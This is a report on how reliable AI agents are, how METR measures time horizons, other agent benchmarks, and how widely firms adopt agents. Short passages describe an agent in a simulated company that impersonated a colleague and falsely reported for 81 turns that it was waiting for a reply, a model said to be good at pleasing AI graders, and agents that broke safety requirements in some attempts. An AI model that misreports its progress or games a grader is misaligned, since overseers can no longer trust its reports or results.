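Repairing nine errors in ten raises an agent's success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The rate still falls as tasks get longer, returning to 37% at 1,000 steps, so the agent will fail if the task is long enough.

The formula is clearly too pessimistic when applied to tokens. With 99.9% of tokens right, fewer than one in 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be correct, yet coding agents routinely write more than that and finish the job. Most tokens have several acceptable alternatives, and a clumsy word rarely spoils what follows. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun conceded the independence of errors was a strong assumption when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 whether a model might drift back towards the truth. A discussion on the forum LessWrong,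 *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, disputes a related inference, that long outputs must be incoherent or false because they differ from the training data.

The argument is stronger for agents, whose mistakes can change files, accounts and bookings. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so errors are not independent. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. That rate is per run, not per error, so it does not map exactly onto the table, but it is far closer to the second row than to the third.

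Smaller models do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, corrected just 18.74% of its wrong steps on two tests of multi-step tool use.

Recovery depends heavily on whether the agent gets a signal that it has gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents operating a computer tended to notice their mistakes but stay stuck. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, but lost track of details over long stretches when no error message prompted them.

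Agents may not correct an error even when they have evidence of it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them, and found that in 72% the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents act on such evidence.

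Reviewers of this research disagree about the shape of the decline. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues that long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents seldom undo an early mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and says runs tend to either finish fine or derail badly. Clustered errors would produce this split, since a run that avoids the first mistake has a good chance of avoiding the rest.

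Developers can also reduce errors without changing the underlying technology. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge the steps of a run, then let an agent attempt each task several times and kept the attempt that Scout rated best. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the bug reports. LeCun describes this generate-and-select approach in his conversation with Manyika and says systems that use it are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, his forecast could come true through additions to language models, without a world model.

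Errors also compound in LeCun's own design, because a world model that predicts 100 steps ahead bases each prediction on the last. To address this, he proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, as a traveller plans a journey without planning every footstep. An agent that writes a plan before editing files does something similar in words.

### Learning from experience instead of human data

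David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that learning from human data, as language models do, was reaching its limits and that agents would soon learn mostly by acting and observing the results. They wanted rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as an exam result or a heart rate, rather than from a human rater's opinion of the agent's plan. They described an era of simulation, when systems mastered games, followed by an era of human data and the coming era of experience.

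A mild version of this is already under way. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on fixing bugs and writing proofs are learning from experience, and Sang and colleagues describe this kind of training as driving the shift to model-native agents. But those agents begin with a language model, and the dispute is over whether they need to. Sutton's more radical position, as Karpathy describes it to Patel, is that one learning algorithm could learn everything from its own contact with the world, as an animal does.

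Karpathy doubts that animals learn by trial and error alone. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned that way, so evolution must have supplied the skill. He calls training on text "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point. Patel replied that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it does knowledge, and Karpathy partly agreed. His objection is that, in practice, nobody knows how to rerun evolution, while imitating internet documents works.

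Silver has since set out to test the stronger version. He left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, the company wants to build a "superlearner" that gets past the "human data ceiling" of language models by learning from its own actions, but the approach is unproven outside closed environments such as Go and StarCraft. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that four of the six new leaders had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar. The money, chips and staff Ineffable has announced show that investors take the idea seriously, but they do not show that it works.

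Google DeepMind, Silver's former employer, has not ruled out a change of technology. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes to superintelligence: larger models, better coordination between agents, AI that improves itself, and a change of technological paradigm. A Russian summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), lists weaknesses that might call for such a change, in areas such as continual learning and modelling the surrounding world. Researchers have not agreed on whether developing existing designs can fix these weaknesses.

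World models could also succeed without displacing language models. AMI Labs is aiming at industrial control, robots, wearable devices and health care, where language models are weakest. A factory could run its machines on a world model and still let staff give instructions through a language model, and the two sides would still disagree about which was the central component.

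## How fast are AI systems getting better at acting on their own?

The most widely cited measure of how well AI systems act on their own is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person. METR wanted a common scale because scores on different tests are not comparable and models soon reach top marks on each new test.

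### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt it. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or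 more. Alexander Barry of METR calculated that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or 32.

Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail after checking for cheating. It then fits a curve that links the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

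Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. If h is 16 hours, an agent with a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, while one with a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 1.6 hours. The table shows both agents' chances of success on tasks of different lengths.

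| Human time for the task | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% | 37% |

Both agents would have the same headline figure of 16 hours, but the second would fail about one in six hour-long tasks. That matters a lot to someone who wants to hand over small jobs without checking them.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

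Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resembles the second agent. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is a little over an hour. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, so the model must also fail for reasons that have little to do with task length.

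An agent with a 50% success rate can also be more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed third, and the user usually doesn't know beforehand which kind of task they have.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a graph based on 50% success does not address. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR's Thomas Kwa explained in January that the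 measurement would also require fewer than 1% of those tasks to be faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero (METR, 2026).

Reliability has improved, at least on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6, which came out a few months earlier.

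### From a few seconds to a working week

The first models in METR's series, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had horizons of a few seconds. The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown since GPT-4.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | January 2026 |
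| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range | May 2026 |
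| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – | November 2026 |

All of these are language models with a harness, so the series measures progress within generative AI.

The January estimates come from a revised version of the test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. Some estimates changed a lot, with GPT-5's rising from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and one GPT-4 version's falling from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

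On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. A term that penalised steep curves had made all the curves slightly too flat, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all of them. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so February press reports that give Opus 4.6 about 14.5 hours are out of date, and the January figures for late-2025 models are somewhat too high.

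METR stands by the corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, but the interval around it runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of long tasks. Barry found that the horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

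METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May. It put the time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few hard tasks.

In November, METR replaced the test with a version that has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the new version's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

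### Small changes in the doubling time

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some press reports on the November update wrongly give the original estimate as four months, which is close to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023. Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on which figure they use.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
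|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |

A 40-hour working week grows to about three weeks after one year at the slowest rate and ten weeks at the fastest. After two years, it grows to about 11 weeks at the slowest rate and about two years of work at the fastest.

Nobody knows the doubling time precisely enough to choose a single growth rate. In January, METR revised its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because it had changed the tasks. That revision alone raised the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9. The confidence interval around the new estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a yearly growth factor between about five and nearly 11.

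How long a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this flat range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so the trend since 2023 probably overstates how much models improved in the two years between them.

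The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve became steeper. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results stay within METR's published intervals, and all of them still show an upward trend.

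METR has seen no slowdown so far. It fitted an exponential curve because that matched the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the fit cannot show when growth might level off.

### Computers, puzzles and paid work

Software tasks suit language models because the internet contains a lot of code and a computer can test the result. Other researchers have tested agents on different kinds of action.

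OSWorld tests AI agents on a virtual computer with ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard to complete tasks such as changing a setting or moving figures between files. At its release in 2024, people completed about 72% of the 369 tasks and the best model about 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. AI went from far behind people to slightly ahead in about two years, and several stronger models have come out since.

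ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions that takes compared with a person. When the foundation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The setup can therefore affect scores considerably, by about 30 points in Astra's case.

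Mowshowitz rated Astra much less favourably as a working tool. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

Scores are lower on work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what agents can do now.

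More recently, the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capability, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one employer, but it knows its own work well enough to notice when a report is wrong.

Agents are also inconsistent in private life. ShellBench, which its developers based on more than ten million anonymised interactions with agents, has tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these results:

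- The agents failed more than a third of all attempts.
- GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.
- In 15.7% of attempts, the agent broke at least one safety requirement.
- In one task, agents overlooked that somebody had to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts will succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time. The harness again affected results, with Meta's Muse Wonder Full scoring 56% in one and 38.1% in another.

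### METR's findings on the pace of progress

METR also examined whether AI is speeding up its own development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

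METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Naam points to a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

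Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

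Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure is accurate and progress has only doubled in speed, most of the extra output did little to improve the models. People may also misjudge their own productivity, and METR took the figure from informal polls and interviews.

### The same agents at work inside OpenAI

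OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real tasks for the company's researchers. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula converts these rates into rough time horizons, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because two success rates are the minimum needed to fit the curve, and 80% lies outside the range that OpenAI measured. Still, it suggests that agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones without supervision.

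Naam reached a similar conclusion from the fuller data. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimates the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a newcomer to the project, and an expert who knows the code can be far quicker. Naam accepts this but thinks it accounts for a factor of ten at most.

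Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The averages in the other tests also hide large differences between tasks.

### What the measurements leave out

METR's original tasks had clear goals, because automatic checking requires them. A manager's request often leaves the goal open, and half of the work may be finding out what the manager meant. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few limit the resources available, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers goes too far, since OpenAI's internal success rates rose over the same period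 as METR's horizons. Still, these differences are a good reason not to equate a horizon of a working week with a week of an employee's work.

All of METR's tasks are for one person or agent working alone, while most jobs that take months involve colleagues. Kwa asks what a horizon of three years would mean. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might need no manager. METR's tasks can't be used to tell which.

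The time horizon also doesn't account for cost. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

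People also have to check the agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes how assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If an agent saves three hours on a task but its work takes two hours to check, the user saves only one. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

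Agents seem to be weakest at tasks whose results no computer can verify, which are also the hardest to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the result did not surprise him.

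AI agents are improving fastest at code and mathematics, probably because reinforcement learning depends on results a computer can check. METR built most of its test from tasks of this kind, so its series tracks the work on which progress is fastest. Choosing a research direction or judging an argument gives slower, less certain feedback, and nobody has yet shown how quickly progress on checkable tasks carries over to that kind of work.

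## Are people and firms moving from generating content to delegating tasks?

People and firms are delegating more tasks to AI, mostly in software, but far more people use it for chat, and the share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media is also rising. Whether delegation has overtaken generation depends on the measure. In June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, produced 63% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined, but only 17% of those customers' active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates both figures from OpenAI's usage records.

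Most other evidence comes from surveys in which managers describe what their company does. Usage records are more reliable because they show what people did, but each set covers only one company's products.

### How many firms use agents?

In Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers and other technology executives, a widely quoted 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the fastest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey (Gartner, *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*). Gartner collected these answers from 2,501 executives around the world in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025). In the next edition of the yearly survey, 37% had deployed agents and another 34% planned to within 12 months (Gartner, *CIO Planning for 2027*, 2026).

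In the same two months of 2025, Gartner asked 360 managers responsible for business software a broader question. In results published that September, 75% said their organisation was piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones (Gartner, 2025). A trial with ten employees would count towards the 75% but not the 17%.

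A survey by the consultancy McKinsey is more useful here because it asked the same people about both chatbots and agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to Willison's technical definition. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation had moved beyond trials and was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, and about 20% said the same of agents.

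Large companies account for nearly all the recent growth in McKinsey's figures. Among companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in one or more departments rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* describes a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Most used off-the-shelf AI products and some were experimenting with agents, though the OECD notes that the sample is not representative.

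### Official surveys rarely ask about agents

Statistical offices don't sell AI products or advice, and they survey ordinary businesses as well as large ones. The table shows recent results from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

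| Office | Dates | What counts as use | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% to 20% |
| Statistics Canada | April to May 2026 | AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | 19.2% |
| ONS | June 2026 | At least one AI technology, in firms with 10 or more employees | 35% |

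Part of any rise in reported business use of AI across November 2025 may come from a change in the Census Bureau's question. Until that month, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. A baker who writes advertisements with a chatbot would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

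None of the three headline questions separates agents from other AI. The ONS breaks its figure down by technology, with language models first at 18% and tools that create visual content second at 16%, but it has no category for agents. Statistics Canada puts "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category, which 28.2% of businesses using AI selected in 2026, up from 24.8% a year earlier. A firm that replaced its chatbot with an agent would give the same answer both times. The share of these businesses using AI-based decision systems rose faster, from 5.7% to 13.7%. That could be a sign of delegation, but the category could also include loan-scoring models, which banks used long before agents.

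The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey that asked businesses about agents. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* describes 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025. Technopolis, one of the firms that ran the research, reports that 16% of businesses used AI. Of those, 85% used tools for generating text or processing language, and agents were the least used technology. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts agents at 7% of AI users, which works out at about 1% of all British businesses. The figure is old for this market, but it is a useful baseline.

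Official figures are lower than the consultancies' partly because most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 American businesses' answers to a special set of AI questions from the Census Bureau. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, so the sample may lean towards firms with an interest in AI. The paper reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of staff. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it.

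Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures. The ONS cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which about 78% of American firms used at least one AI technology. Estimates of general AI use in the United States range from 18% to 78%, so a single percentage for agents deserves little trust unless we know who was surveyed and what they were asked.

### How adoption figures mislead

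Some reports treat plans as results. Gartner describes the 34% of respondents planning to deploy agents within a year as "effectively doubling active deployment rates", although none of them had deployed any yet. Firms' short-term plans for AI in general have become a fairly good guide to later adoption, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found that adoption by mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of the year.

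That record covers only six months and includes any kind of AI. A firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but deploying agents takes more preparation, and the two-year plans that Gartner collected run until mid-2027.

A firm can also honestly but wrongly report having an agent. Software companies have an incentive to sell ordinary chatbots and fixed scripts as agents, which critics call "agent washing", and their customers may well report having agents in the next survey. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but that only a small minority have them in meaningful production beyond what the consultancy calls "agentish" chatbots. Forrester's summary gives neither the sample nor a figure for that minority, so the size of the gap is unclear.

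Buyers and builders also disagree about what "agentic AI" means. In December 2025 Nylas, a communications software company, asked 1,026 developers, product managers and technology leaders to define it. According to PPC Land, 58.6% chose workflow engines that trigger actions across systems, 46.7% chose chat-based assistants and 45.6% chose automated background jobs or schedulers, with respondents able to pick more than one. A scheduler that emails the same sales report every Monday doesn't use the result of one step to choose the next, and offices had such programs decades before language models.

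Companies that use real agents may still delegate little to them. PYMNTS, a publisher of business research, reported in November 2026 that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI. But 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval.

An agent that must ask for approval before every step still meets the technical definition because it chooses the steps, but it saves its user much less time. In the Lisbon example, approving the payment takes a few seconds, but also approving every flight search and calendar check would take nearly as long as booking the trip by hand.

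Among the people Nylas surveyed, 38.1% required approval for every action, 52.6% for some actions, and 4% for none. Yet 58.7% described their current agentic AI as autonomous systems that carry out complex workflows without human intervention. Most of that group were either describing an ambition or overlooking the approvals they required. Respondents were more willing to trust agents with small jobs, and 64.9% would let one send internal reminders unsupervised, while 29.9% would let one change system settings.

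The Nylas survey also shows how a seller's choice of respondents can shape the result. It found that 48% were building agentic AI, but nearly 80% already helped to build agents or influenced decisions about them at work. The 48% is therefore almost useless as an estimate for businesses in general. The answers about approval are still informative, because they come from people who know the systems and because they run against the seller's interest.

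### The same users, counted in different ways

Usage records partly avoid the problem of definitions because a company can count who opened which product. Johnston and colleagues compared users on OpenAI's personal plans, users on its business plans and OpenAI's own staff. They calculated how many active users in each group had used Codex in the previous 28 days and what share of the group's output tokens came from Codex.

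| Measure, June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

On business plans, only 17.3% of users used Codex, an agent, but it produced 63.3% of output tokens, with ChatGPT producing the rest. The average Codex user therefore got about ten times as much output from Codex as the average business user got from ChatGPT. On personal plans, the ratio was about 20 or more.

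In outside organisations, the average engineer got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers received. Both can be true if a few engineers use Codex heavily. For example, if three engineers each get 1,000 tokens, all from ChatGPT, and a fourth gets 27,000, all from Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 25%, but Codex produces 90% of the tokens. For people in legal jobs, the average Codex share was 1.9%, and Codex produced 17.6% of the tokens.

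Token counts overstate delegation, because agents write a lot that nobody reads, such as search requests and tests. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which gives a similar figure of 64% for enterprise customers in June, acknowledges that a short answer can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. Counting users understates delegation, because someone who tried Codex once in four weeks counts as much as someone who ran it all day.

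Neither measure establishes what people did inside each product. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. If ChatGPT handled more than about three times as many turns as Codex, it also handled more turns that used tools. Some of those were probably single web searches, however, and Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for how independently a system acts.

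Spending is harder to divide between chatbots and agents. OpenAI's subscriptions cover both ChatGPT and Codex, so its revenue doesn't show which one customers paid for. Companies' budgets are a rough alternative measure. Gartner's latest survey found that executives expected funding for agentic AI to rise by 31.8% on average, compared with 3.7% for IT budgets as a whole. But these growth rates don't show whether companies already spend more on agents than on chatbots.

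The number of users is the better guide to whether people's main use has shifted. By that measure, it had not shifted by June 2026, when fewer than one in a hundred people on personal plans and about one in six on business plans used Codex. Codex use at work was growing fast, however. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of users at outside organisations who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025.

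All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells both products, as The Next Web points out. Two of the six researchers were outside academics, and OpenAI paid them as contractors on the study. The records also leave out competitors' products, so the figures could understate delegation as well. For example, a programmer who asks ChatGPT for recipes and delegates code to Anthropic's Claude Code would count only as a chat user.

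### Software work comes first

Codex users mostly delegate software work, including writing code, understanding existing code, testing changes and running systems. In a sample of more than ten million messages from businesses, OpenAI found that coding and running systems or agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT.

OpenAI attributes this partly to code being easy to check, which also helps explain why agents have improved so fast at coding. It adds that progress in coding speeds up AI research, which gives AI companies their own reason to work on coding first.

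In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent itself with coding agents. This is stronger evidence of delegation than a claim to have adopted agents, because it describes a purchasing decision. However, the figure includes firms that decided against buying only a single feature, and the survey did not establish how well the in-house replacements work.

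Agent use is spreading beyond engineering, from a very low base. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users in enterprise legal departments grew 108-fold between February and June 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers. A rise from 10 users to 1,080, for example, would be a 108-fold increase. The work is often still technical, and coding accounts for almost 60% of the messages that design departments send to agents. Some designers may now ask Codex to build prototypes they once requested from colleagues.

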